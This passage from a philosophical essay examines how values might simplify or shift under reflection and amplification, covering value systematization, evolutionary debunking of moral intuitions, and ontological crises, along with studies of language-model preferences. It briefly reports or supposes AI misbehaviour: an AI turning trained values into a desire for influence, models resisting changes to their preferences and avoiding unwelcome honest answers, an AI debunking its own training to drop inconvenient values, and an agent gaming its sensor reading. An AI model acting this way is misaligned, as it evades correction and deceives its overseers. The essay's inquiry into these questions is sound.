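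Other readers doubted that people who announce a simple principle have changed their values. One compared the principle to a map and the person's values to the territory. Someone who acts on the principle against her old values will probably feel bad, because she still has them. Another thought that many self-described hardcore utilitarians were closer to people in whom a somewhat confused verbal part of the mind conflicted with the rest. If so, a utilitarian's theory can be very simple while her apparent values remain as complex as anyone's.

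Ngo also describes an opposite process, *concretization*, in which values become more specific. A person who cares about friendship in general may gradually come to care mostly about a few particular friends. Concretization can preserve attachments that a utilitarian would dissolve, but it can also make values simpler. If a mind reduces all but one of its values to a single principle, the value it left out takes up a disproportionate amount of room, and the mind can simplify its values a lot by dropping it.

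### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation shows how this trade-off works. All the numbers are invented. Suppose Ruth has firm judgments about 20 cases and chooses the set of rules with the lowest cost, where

cost = *s* × length of the rules in bits + *c* × number of judgments overturned.

Here *s* is the penalty she gives a theory for each bit of length, and *c* is the penalty for each judgment she has to give up. A plural list like Ross's takes 60 bits and lets her keep all her judgments, while a single rule takes 10 bits and requires her to give up six. The single rule has the lower total penalty when 10*s* + 6*c* is less than 60*s*. With *s* = 1, that means *c* must be below about 8.3. If the penalty for length halves, so that *s* = 0.5, *c* must be below about 4.2.

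Ruth may also have options in between. Suppose a pair of principles, perhaps benevolence and justice, takes 25 bits and overturns two judgments. With *c* fixed at 5, the costs are:

| Cost per bit (*s*) | Plural list | Two principles | Single rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 50 | Single rule |
| 1 | 60 | 35 | 40 | Two principles |
| 0.5 | 30 | 22.5 | 35 | Two principles |
| 0.25 | 15 | 16.25 | 32.5 | Plural list |

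So a mind that can easily handle long rules has less reason to simplify. Ngo similarly expects that advanced AI systems probably won't need simplicity as much as we do, because human brains are much more limited in size and data than artificial neural networks are. The same reasoning applies to people if amplification gives them more memory and processing power.

But amplification might lower *c* as well as *s*. If Ruth became less attached to her particular judgments as she became more intelligent, she might simplify after all. Ngo also says that some people systematize far more than others who are about equally intelligent, which suggests that *s* depends partly on temperament. And a short rule can be hard to use. Working out what "Produce the most happiness" requires can take a very long time. Ngo answers that utilitarians save effort by settling on useful habits and following them most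 of the time, while people with many rules spend a lot of effort on conflicts between them. He gives the example of religious scholars who endlessly debate how each rule in a scripture applies to modern life.

### Caring about more because one understands more

Amplification could also lengthen the list of human values. In the AI alignment essay *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, the pseudonymous writer Q Home (2025) argues that people can only care about things they can comprehend or influence fairly easily. People care about diamonds and what they look like, for example, but hardly anyone cares about the quantum entanglements between a diamond's atoms and those of other objects. The essay also presents new values as growing out of older, simpler ones that resemble them. People come to care about subtle pleasures because these are like plain ones, and about complicated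 ideas of fairness because they already cared about simple ones.

If that is right, Ruth should come to care about more complicated things as she becomes able to comprehend them. She already loves Bach, and if she could follow six melodies as easily as she now follows two, she might love music that sounds like noise to her today. Q Home defends the principle only for present-day people and makes no forecast about amplified ones. One commenter, who wanted a better mind, expected it to have more articulate preferences and wondered whether repeated improvements would make those preferences ever more exacting. The commenter was mildly hopeful that the process would stop at a mind content to stay as it was.

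Q Home also mentions that prehistoric people already valued friendship, love and adventure, and that enormous advances in knowledge and technology have not changed human values much, which seems to count against the forecast. However, the people who lived through those advances had brains about as capable as their ancestors', so we can learn little from them about people with better brains.

Another commenter thought the principle was false even now, because we never fully comprehend our friends, and part of the point of having friends is that they can surprise us. The reply was that we can care about a comprehensible fact about something we don't comprehend, such as whether a friend is safe. This reply is good, but it weakens the argument about amplification. If Ruth can already care about minds she doesn't understand, she has less need to understand more before she can care about new things.

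A reader of *Value systematization* compared moral reasoning to chess, where experts follow more detailed rules with more exceptions as they improve. But intricate play can serve the single goal of winning, as it does in Go, so Ruth's new love of difficult music might only be a new way of getting pleasure. If she would happily swap the music for a drug that produced exactly the same pleasure, she has found a new means to an old end. If she would refuse, she has probably added a value to her list.

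### Do language models simplify their values?

Ngo proposed value systematization largely to explain how the values of AI systems might change. He worried, for example, that an AI trained to appear trustworthy and form emotional bonds with people might systematize these values into a general desire for influence. He admitted that the idea was very speculative. Researchers have since tested whether language models' preferences become more orderly as the models become more capable, which is a related but different question.

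Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and five proprietary models and asked which outcome each model would prefer. They put the question repeatedly and in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever option has a particular label. Then they fitted a statistical model in which every outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The probability that a language model prefers *x* to *y* is

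P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the language model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. That looks rather like Ngo's conservatism, although the models were only choosing between descriptions of futures.

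To get closer to real choices, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. They also found fewer cycles and stronger preferences in more capable models. The preferences were quite varied. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, and they preferred well-written questions and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a few principles could account for all this, but they describe nothing like a reduction to a single value.

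Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) disagree in *Incoherent Values?*, which uses a harder test. They took statements from the 2025 study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers a better version to a worse one should choose the better version over a given unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses the worse one. Across 100 sets of statements and 16 model configurations, the choices met this standard in 59.5 per cent of cases on average, and the best configuration reached 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models saw two versions side by side, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time.

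The standard is strict, because one small dip among seven win rates counts as a failure. Seven different rates in random order would rise throughout only once in 5,040 times, so the models are far from random. The two sets of findings may also be compatible. Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list are often far apart in value, so cycles should be rare. But neighbouring versions of one statement are close in value, so a model can easily put them in the wrong order.

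Larger models did not reliably score higher on this test. With reasoning switched off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3 per cent, the middle one 54.1 and the largest 41.3. Reasoning before answering raised these scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6, but another model, GLM-4.5, did worse with reasoning than without it. Reasoning is the closest these experiments come to reflection, and in GPT-5.4 it helped least on religion, where the largest version improved only from 7 to 10 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text.

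Even consistent choices may not reveal much about what a model will do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) rewarded good work with outcomes the models had said they preferred. The models worked no better than when they were offered an outcome they disliked or no reward at all. Preferences can also change with context. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences stayed stable when they changed the language of the questions or surrounded the questions with software code, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports larger shifts when researchers varied the setting in which a model was supposedly working. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes mostly held, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by large factors.

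Even if larger models really are more coherent, their values would not necessarily be simpler. Someone could rank 500 outcomes by drawing them from a hat. The ranking would contain no cycles, but it would take about 3,770 bits to write down, because no shorter rule generates it. The rule "always choose the first option" is very short, but it produces contradictory preferences when someone swaps the options. The utilities in the 2025 study are closer in complexity to the ranking from the hat than to Sidgwick's principle, because Mazeika and colleagues fitted a separate average and variance to each outcome, or about 1,000 numbers in all. To test for systematization, researchers would need to check whether a few features, such as the amount of happiness in each outcome, predict those utilities better in more capable models.

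Even a positive result would be weak evidence about Ruth. The question about her is what happens when one person with existing attachments becomes more intelligent, whereas comparing a small model with a large one is like comparing two different people. The large model never had the small model's values to keep or give up. Language models also learn much of what they express from human writing, including that of utilitarians, and developers then train them further to give acceptable answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have preferences more similar to one another, and they suspect that overlapping training data is a main cause. If many large models did favour one simple principle, the cause might be something like reflection, or it might be the texts they were all trained on.

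## Explaining moral intuitions away by their origins

Sidgwick and Ross disagreed about whether to give up a principle or a firm moral judgment when the two conflict. Another way to settle the conflict is to ask what caused the judgment. A *debunking argument* is an argument that a moral belief loses its support once we know its cause, because the cause had nothing to do with right and wrong. Ruth could follow such an argument without becoming more intelligent, because she would only need to learn something about herself.

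Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the idea with an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true. (One species of baobab does in fact grow wild there.) But you no longer have any reason to hold it. If T means that the belief is true and B means that you have it, then

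P(T given B) = P(B given T) × P(T) / [P(B given T) × P(T) + P(B given not-T) × P(not-T)].

The pill works equally well whether or not the belief is true, so P(B given T) equals P(B given not-T). P(T given B) therefore equals P(T), which means that your belief is not evidence about trees.

If a pill had instead made Ruth love Bach, she might be annoyed to find out, but the music would sound as good as before. Debunking arguments mainly threaten values that involve a belief, such as the belief that she *ought* to put her own children first, and do much less to weaken a value that is only a liking or an attachment.

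### The switch and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can save them by pulling a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people think you may pull the switch. In another version, you stand on a footbridge above the track next to a very large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it. Most people think you may not push him, although in both cases acting kills one person and saves five.

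Philosophers have long looked for a principle that would justify both answers. One candidate, from Kant, is that we must not use a person merely as a means. Pushing the stranger uses his body to stop the trolley, while the person on the side track happens to be in the way. But the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body did not stop it. Turning the trolley then uses that person's body too, and most people still find it acceptable.

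Joshua Greene, a psychologist who trained as a philosopher, tried to explain the two answers instead of justifying them. According to his *dual-process theory*, moral judgments come partly from quick, automatic emotional responses and partly from slower, deliberate reasoning about costs and benefits. The thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong emotional response, while the thought of pulling a switch hardly does. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2007), Greene compares this emotion to an alarm, which gives a simple command. He suspects that weighing lives also involves emotion, but one more like a currency, which registers how much each thing matters. He also thinks the alarm is very old, since our ancestors were hurting each other at close range long before they could reason abstractly.

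### The first brain scans

Greene and four co-authors tested the theory in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). In each of two experiments, nine undergraduates read 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner and pressed a button to call the proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Some of the dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to take a bus or a train. The researchers classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the action would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group and the harm did not come from diverting an existing threat. The footbridge dilemma was personal, and so was throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The switch dilemma was impersonal, like keeping the money from a lost wallet.

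Personal dilemmas produced more activity in three brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. The second experiment largely repeated these results, although the difference in one working-memory area disappeared. In the same experiment, people who approved of a personal harm took longer to answer than people who condemned one, but there was no such difference for the other dilemmas. Greene inferred that the people who approved had to overcome their emotions first.

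That last result did not hold up. McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) showed in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* that the effect was an artifact, and Greene (2009) agreed in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*. Several of the "personal" dilemmas proposed a harm that would do very little good, so nearly everyone condemned it quickly. For example, if people take seven seconds on each of ten hard cases, whatever their answer, and approve in five, but take four seconds on each of ten easy cases and always say "no", then the average "yes" takes seven seconds and the average "no" takes five, even though nobody had to overcome an intuition to say "yes".

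Greene kept the theory because he already had other evidence for it. In a 2008 experiment that used only difficult personal dilemmas, he and his colleagues gave people a simultaneous second mental task. The extra task slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their other judgments. Greene, Nystrom and colleagues had also found more activity during utilitarian judgments in a brain region associated with cognitive control (*The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, 2004). In another group's study, patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotion made about five times as many utilitarian judgments as other people.

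Together, these findings make it fairly likely that emotion is part of what stops people from pushing the stranger, but they don't show that people would be right to ignore that emotion. The patients became more utilitarian because of an injury, and nobody would conclude that it had made them wiser. Greene and his co-authors said in 2001 that they had not shown any judgment to be right or wrong, and the moral conclusions came later.

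### From a cause to a verdict

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene applies the theory to moral philosophy. He contrasts *consequentialism*, the view that only consequences ultimately matter, with *deontology*, which emphasises rules, rights and duties. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, while Kant's ethics and most people's judgments about the footbridge case are deontological. Greene suspects that deontological philosophers are mostly rationalising. In his view, they feel strongly that an act is forbidden, cannot see where the feeling comes from, and construct a theory of rights to make sense of it.

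Greene illustrates this with Alice, who goes on many dates and afterwards praises some of the men for their wit and criticises others for being self-absorbed. A friend notices that she has liked every man over six foot four and nobody shorter. Her talk about wit now looks like rationalisation, and the friend can see this without examining her reasons. Greene thinks deontologists face a similar series of coincidences. Their complicated theory forbids pushing the stranger but permits pulling the switch, which happens to match their emotions. So do their theories that we must save a child drowning in front of us but have no comparable duty to save starving children far away.

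Kant is an awkward example for Greene in one respect, because he held that we must not lie even to a murderer who asks where our friend is hiding, which goes against nearly everyone's feelings. Greene admits that Kant was following his theory here, and adds that present-day Kantians are keen to explain the case away. Whatever that may suggest about them, Kant's example shows that a deontologist, like a utilitarian, can reason his way to a conclusion he finds uncomfortable.

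Singer, the Australian philosopher best known for his work on animals and global poverty, had drawn a similar conclusion in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). For most of our history people could only hurt each other at close range, so we evolved emotional responses to that kind of violence. Switches that divert trolleys are far too recent to have had the same effect. Singer then asks what moral difference it makes that someone killed in a way that was possible a million years ago, and not in a way that became possible in the last two hundred. He answers that it makes none. The death of one person is a lesser tragedy than the death of five, so we should push the stranger. (He adds that we might still not want to praise people who are capable of it, in case they do it on other occasions.)

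Singer also uses this argument against reflective equilibrium. If many of our considered judgments are evolved reactions to life in small groups, he sees little point in building a theory to fit them. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can reply that a person should consider evidence about the origins of her judgments as she reflects. Singer accepts this, but says a method that lets her reject all her ordinary moral beliefs is close to empty. It would make a practical difference to Ruth whether she treated her judgments as evidence until she had a reason to doubt them, or as suspect from the start.

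Singer's essay relies partly on the reaction times that later turned out to be an artifact. He took them as the best sign that some people reason their way past an initial emotion. The 2008 experiment partly replaces that evidence by suggesting that utilitarian answers take mental effort. But effort doesn't guarantee truth, since people also work hard on bad arguments.

### Berker's objection

Selim Berker, a philosopher at Harvard, replied to both of them in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). The most promising version of their argument, he thought, goes roughly like this:

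1. Deontological intuitions respond to how personal a harm is.
2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So deontological intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant.
4. Consequentialist intuitions respond only to things that matter, such as the number of deaths.
5. So we should trust consequentialist intuitions and discount deontological ones.

Brain scans contribute nothing to steps 2 and 4, which are moral judgments that someone could make without experiments. They are hardly needed for step 1 either, because we can find out what people respond to by asking them about different versions of the cases. So the argument doesn't depend on the neuroscience. A deontologist will also reject step 4, because someone who counts only deaths may be overlooking something that matters, such as whether the victim has a right not to be pushed.

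Berker also doubted step 1. He used a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which the five people are sitting on a giant turntable. You can swing them out of the trolley's way, but the turntable will then hit and kill a bystander. This meets the 2001 criteria for a personal harm, yet many people think it is permissible. Greene has since treated those criteria as a first guess, and in 2009 he listed other features that might set off the alarm, including physical contact and whether the harm is intended. Step 2 becomes much harder to defend if the alarm responds to intention rather than to physical contact, because hardly anyone thinks touching a person makes killing him worse, but many people, and most legal systems, treat intention as morally important.

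Greene answered in a 2014 article, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, that a scientific finding can matter without settling anything by itself. If researchers discover that the defendant's race influences juries in capital cases, we should trust those juries less. That conclusion also depends on the moral premise that race is irrelevant, but we already accept that premise, and without the research we might never have known that it applied.

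Berker seems right that the brain scans could be removed from the argument without weakening it, and Greene seems right that people often don't know what they are responding to. But this means debunking can do less than it first appears to. When Ruth learned that some of her anger at unfairness was envy, she could discount that part because she already thought envy was a bad reason to be angry. The discovery helped her apply a standard she already had, but it would not reduce all her values to one unless she already believed that everything else was irrelevant.

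In *Deontology Defended*, Heinzelmann (2018) objects to an earlier step in the argument. She finds it implausible that emotions of this kind would produce deontological judgments in particular, and thinks it at least as plausible that emotion determines all moral judgments. If so, learning about the role of emotion gives Ruth no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

### Concern for welfare evolved too

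If an evolutionary origin discredits a value, concern for welfare is also suspect, because animals that disliked injury and looked after their young left more descendants than animals that didn't. Singer anticipated part of this objection. He accepts that even utilitarians must start from an intuition, for example that five deaths are worse than one. But he thinks this intuition is different, because evolution would have given us concern for our relatives and allies, not for humanity as a whole. He quotes David Hume's remark that there is no such passion as the love of mankind merely as such. Singer suggests that the intuition is rational, like Sidgwick's axiom that one person's good is no more important than another's.

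Sharon Street, an American philosopher, made the objection much more general in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what people value. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, and Street asks realists how that influence is related to these truths. If there is no relation, it would be an astonishing coincidence if our values were anywhere near the truth. She compares it to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine where the boat goes. If there is a relation, realists presumably have to say that our ancestors had more descendants because they could perceive moral truths. A simpler explanation is that parents who cared about their children had more surviving children, whether or not they ought to have cared.

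Street argues that thinking harder does not solve the problem, because people assess each value by relying on other values that natural selection also influenced. An amplified Ruth would reason better, but from the same contaminated starting points.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied to Street in 2012, in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason*. They proposed that we can trust an intuition if careful reflection leaves us convinced that it is self-evident, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if there is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or some other process that doesn't track the truth. They think universal benevolence meets all three conditions. Selection would have worked against people who cared about distant strangers as much as about themselves, so something else must explain why thinkers in several traditions arrived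 at this principle. They argue that selection favoured a general ability to reason because it was useful, and that this ability also lets people grasp truths that didn't help their ancestors survive, as in advanced mathematics.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer also used the test against egoism, which Sidgwick had been unable to refute. They argue that the apparent rationality of egoism has an obvious evolutionary explanation and that of universal benevolence has none, so only benevolence survives the test, reducing Sidgwick's two principles to one. This is the clearest case in the debate of self-understanding simplifying a set of values where reasoning alone had failed to.

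But universal benevolence doesn't tell Ruth what anyone's good consists of. The philosopher Guy Kahane pointed out in 2014 that our beliefs about this, such as the belief that pain is bad, have obvious evolutionary explanations. If Ruth has to discard that belief along with her partiality, she will be impartial but have no idea what is good for anyone. A hedonist can answer that she knows pain is bad from feeling it, and doesn't need to trust evolution. That is a reasonable answer, but, as with Dai's demand for reasons, Ruth could defend her partiality toward her children in the same way.

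Universal benevolence can also be explained without appealing to special insight. People may have started with concern for their families and extended it as they came to trade, argue and live with more people, partly because it is hard to persuade strangers by saying "I matter more than you". If so, the principle's cause doesn't track the truth either, and the principle fails the third condition.

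### Values without independent truths

Street concludes that people should give up realism, not their values. She defends *constructivism*, the view that what is valuable for a person depends on that person's own attitudes, once they are consistent and informed by the relevant facts. On this view, the match between our values and the truth about them is unsurprising, because our values determine that truth. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Nobody worries that history might have led us to false beliefs about table manners, since a different history would have produced different manners.

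A constructivist Ruth could therefore accept everything Street says about evolution and go on loving her children, but she would lose the belief that the universe requires her to love them. Losing that belief might badly shake someone who thinks of her values as discoveries, while others might barely notice.

Constructivism does not protect every value, though. Dale and Saad imagine a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would drop this belief if she fully understood its evolutionary origin. On a constructivist view, the belief is false for her even now, so evidence about its origin is evidence against it. Because the effect depends on how each person would react, two people could learn the same facts about the same value, and one could keep it while the other gives it up, without either making a mistake.

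Katia Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, doubts that Street's argument even succeeds against realists. To show that evolution has probably led us to false moral beliefs, we have to compare those beliefs with the moral truth. If we may use some of them for the comparison, such as the belief that pain is bad, we can also check the others against them and correct the ones that fail. Without any moral beliefs to rely on, we have no idea what the moral truth is like, so we can't say that evolution has probably led us away from it. In the pill calculation, this second case amounts to asking what value P(T) should have once we have set aside everything we believed about T.

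The dispute about realism is unresolved, but the more values a debunking argument covers, the less it supports simplicity. A narrow argument removes some of Ruth's values and leaves others to take their place. Street's argument applies to universal benevolence as much as to partiality, honesty or love of Bach, so Ruth either loses confidence in all of them or keeps them all but changes her view of what they are.

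### Williams and the loss of concepts

The English philosopher Bernard Williams expected reflection to remove values, but not to replace them with a simple rule. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he was especially interested in *thick* ethical concepts, such as "cruel", "brave" and "chaste". Calling a man cruel both describes and condemns him. The description limits how we can use the word, since a man who feeds a stray dog out of kindness is not cruel, whatever we feel about him. Thin concepts such as "right" and "good" have much less descriptive content.

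Williams imagined a *hypertraditional society*, in which everyone lives in much the same way and hardly anyone reflects on it. Suppose Ruth's great-grandmother grew up in a village like this. The villagers call some women chaste and others not. They agree about how to use the word, have evidence for their judgments, and take a judgment back if the evidence turns out to be wrong. Williams thought we could say that such people have ethical knowledge. The great-grandmother believes that her neighbour is chaste, the belief is true by the standards for using the word, and she would not have believed it if her neighbour had behaved differently.

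Then the villagers start to reflect on why chastity should matter so much, and why it matters more in women. They learn about other societies that manage without the idea, and after a while they can no longer use the word sincerely. They have stopped making judgments of that kind, so they no longer know something they used to know, even though they never found out that the neighbour was unchaste. This is the sense in which Williams said that reflection can destroy knowledge. Ruth is in the same position today. She could work out whom her great-grandmother would have called chaste, but she would only use the word herself in quotation marks.

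A critic can reply that the villagers never had this knowledge. Calling a woman chaste implies that she deserves respect for it, and if she doesn't, the judgment was always false. On this view, reflection exposed a mistake and destroyed nothing worth having. Williams considered a reading that would support this reply, in which the villagers are trying to state truths about value that hold for everyone. But he thought we could also see their judgments as part of living their way of life. Judgments of that sort do not imply an answer to whether that way of life is the best one, which the villagers have never asked.

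The critic and Williams agree about what happens to the villagers' values but disagree about whether to call it a correction or a loss. The answer depends on what ethical judgments are for. Williams did not think every loss of this kind was regrettable. People who reflect may learn a lot about history and human nature, and they may be glad to be rid of some of their old concepts. He also thought they could not simply decide to go back.

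Singer expects reason to supply a principle once the unreliable intuitions are gone. Williams disagreed. He thought that theorists who want to reduce ethics to a few thin concepts, such as "right", "good" and "welfare", assume we have too many ethical ideas, when our real problem is having too few. A mind with only those concepts would have less to think with. If he is right, a Ruth who understood herself perfectly could lose many of her values without gaining a system to replace them.

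Some thick concepts survive reflection better than others. "Cruel" has survived a great deal of it, perhaps because people who ask why cruelty matters to them usually find the reasons they expected. In many places, "chaste" survived only until people asked why chastity mattered. This suggests roughly testing each of Ruth's values by whether she could learn its true explanation and still be willing to act on it. Probably only some of her values would pass.

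### Debunking arguments as a test for AI

Dale and Saad argue that AI developers cannot avoid debunking arguments, whatever they decide to align AI systems with. If a system is meant to do what people prefer, people may prefer to take good evidence about their values into account. If it follows a vote or some other procedure, the arguments may change how people vote, or whose preferences the procedure should include. If it promotes some moral standard directly, the arguments may show that the standard is mistaken. Even unsound arguments could cause trouble, since a powerful AI could be persuaded by them.

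Keeping AI systems away from debunking arguments would probably fail. The premises are scattered through the training data, and a capable system could rediscover the arguments. It might also notice that someone had hidden them and infer that they are strong. Training a system to accept every debunking argument would be worse, since the system would soon abandon most human values. Dale and Saad therefore consider training it to accept some and reject others, but they think it could easily draw the wrong lesson. A system that learns to reject prejudice against animals because this prejudice comes from tribal instincts might reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

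An AI could also apply the argument to itself. Its developers trained it to have values they chose, and people often try to influence others' values in ways that have little to do with truth. A system that took debunking seriously might compare its training to the pill. It might also look for debunking arguments against any of its values it found inconvenient, as people sometimes do.

Dale and Saad think that when a debunking argument calls for drastic revision, a system aligned with human values should err on the side of changing too little, and that people should be able to correct it. Responding badly to these arguments could make a safe AI dangerous, though responding well would not make a dangerous one safe. They compare humanity to a child with a long life ahead of her, who can recover from many mistakes but not from adopting a goal that ruins her whole future.

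This caution is sensible for a powerful system, but if humans really are prejudiced against animals, a system that waits for people to change their minds will go along with a great deal of suffering in the meantime. The case for waiting also depends on people still being able to change their minds later, and a system that entrenched their present values could prevent that.

Dale and Saad suggest a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only if enough of them agree. For example, they propose training three copies of GPT-4, a leading model when they were writing, to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would give the copies fabricated evidence that our belief in the badness of premature death evolved for reasons unconnected with any moral fact. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person, who doesn't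 really exist, to slightly increase the parliament's budget. If the rules require a unanimous vote, one vote against would prevent the killing.

The protection this gives depends on whether the members make different mistakes. If a bad argument has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each member independently, it will persuade all three only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). If they all share the same weakness, it will persuade all three 20 per cent of the time, and the parliament adds no protection. Shared weaknesses are a concern because Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have increasingly similar preferences. Dale and Saad also concede that the approach suits situations in which doing nothing is fairly safe, which is not true of driving on a motorway.

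*Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology*, a post on the Alignment Forum, would use the same science in nearly the opposite way. It proposes evolutionary psychology as the basis for defining "human values", together with a theory of when people get their own values wrong. One likely source of error is a situation unlike those in which the values evolved. Singer discounts our reaction to the footbridge because it evolved for an ancient kind of violence. On the post's approach, that reaction looks like a human value working normally, and our reaction to the switch may be the mistaken one, because a modern device lets us kill someone without feeling much about it. Ruth, or an AI trying to act on her values, cannot tell which reaction to correct just from knowing where the two came from.

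## Finding out that the self is not what it seemed

Debunking arguments are about where a value came from. Ruth could also discover that the thing she values does not exist, or is nothing like what she had imagined, and then it hardly matters how she came to value it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of problem an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how it behaves. If the agent switches to a better model that leaves out the things its goals refer to, it no longer knows what its goals require.

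De Blanc imagines an artificial agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. Someone then replaces its physics with quantum mechanics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new theory, and the agent's new model may not include them at all, so the agent cannot tell whether a given state of the world is one it wants.

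Programmers could avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about its own sensor readings, which it will still have whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the room, not the reading, and an agent that cares only about the reading may find an easier way to get it.

He prefers to translate the old goal into the new model. Suppose U(*o*) is the value the agent gave to each old state *o*. De Blanc looks for a function that matches each new state *s* with the old state it most resembles, or spreads it over several old states with different probabilities. Then

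value of *s* = sum over all old states *o* of P(*o* given *s*) × U(*o*).

He chooses the function, and another in the opposite direction, so that each model can reproduce as accurately as possible the other's predictions of what will follow from each action and what the agent will observe.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand and wants to be at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five places. The best translation matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle place about equally between the old second and third places, so the agent still wants to be at the right-hand end. If it had wanted to be in the third of the four places, the same translation would give the fourth of the five a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

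These answers are sensible, but the example is easy because the corridor still has a right-hand end. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would need too much computation for large models. He adds that people face ontological crises too, and that we should find out how they deal with them.

### Selfishness, pain and apples

Dai discussed the human case in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. He starts with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and whose model of the world consists of everyday objects. A prankster "upgrades" the model to particle physics, and the robot crashes, because its goal needs a list of objects with shapes and colours and the new model contains only particles.

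Dai thinks people resemble the robot before the prank. In their everyday model of the world, they themselves, other people and dumb matter are all basic. This makes it easy for Ruth to be selfish, because she only has to treat the thing labelled "me" differently from everything else. A mind that pictured the world as particles would need a detailed description of itself to know which particles to favour. Dai's other example is pleasure and pain. People think of an amount of pain as something like a tag attached to a person, but physics contains no such tags, and nobody knows which patterns of particles should have one.

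People avoid the crisis by keeping the everyday model, along with their old values, and consulting physics on the few occasions when it helps. Dai calls this rather clever but doubts that it would still work if people had vast numbers of copies of themselves or merged into group minds. There may be no principled way to translate human values into a more accurate model, and people who dislike arbitrariness would then have good reason to feel that nothing matters. One reader had already been through something similar. After concluding that the universe had no meaning, the reader was depressed for about two weeks, then decided that people care about things because they are built to care, and enjoyed life more than before.

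Another reader was unimpressed by the problem, and said that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made them any harder to eat. This reply works for apples, because atoms explain what apples are without showing that apples don't exist. Physicists can likewise explain temperature in quantum terms, so the agent with the thermostat can keep its goal and only needs a better definition of temperature. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that learning that a thing is not real is much worse than learning that it is not fundamental.

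But the reply works less well for pain. When a sceptic asked for a serious moral problem that an ontological crisis had caused, someone mentioned the question of when a fetus or an animal can feel pain that matters morally. Exactly where pain begins matters far more to people than exactly where an apple stops being an apple. Amplification would probably produce many more borderline cases, because some forms of it would change what minds are like.

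### Ancestors who are no longer there

Dai considers loss of faith in God a mild crisis, since a world of people and matter is not very different from a world of God, people and matter. He also suspects that believers who say all their duties come from God have other values to fall back on. The case is harder if someone's values do depend on beings that turn out not to exist.

Suppose a woman in Ruth's great-grandmother's village believes that her ancestors survive death and watch over the family. She looks after her elderly aunt, farms the family's land, leaves food on the graves and refuses to marry an outsider, and she says she does each of these things because it makes the ancestors happy. Then she comes to believe that the dead no longer exist.

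She could drop everything she did for the ancestors' sake and keep the few things she values for other reasons, such as singing. That would make her values much simpler. Or she could keep all her values without the old reason. She would look after her aunt because her aunt matters, which sounds like an improvement, but she would also keep leaving food for ancestors who aren't there.

She might instead reinterpret her old aim of "making the ancestors happy" as doing what they would have wanted. De Blanc's method would probably give a similar result, because it matches states by their causes, their effects and what the agent observes, and a well-kept grave looks the same whether or not anyone is watching. She would keep her way of life, but it would no longer be a way of making anyone happy.

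Finally, she could revise her values in part. Perhaps she would have looked after her aunt anyway, and the ancestors only gave her a pleasant justification, while her refusal to marry an outsider depended entirely on the false belief. This seems the most reasonable response, but she can only do it if she knows which of her values depended on the ancestors, and people are often wrong about why they do things. Accurate self-understanding would therefore help her give up fewer of her values. It might not settle every case, though, because she may have begun looking after her aunt only to please the ancestors and since become very fond of her.

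### Parfit on being the same person

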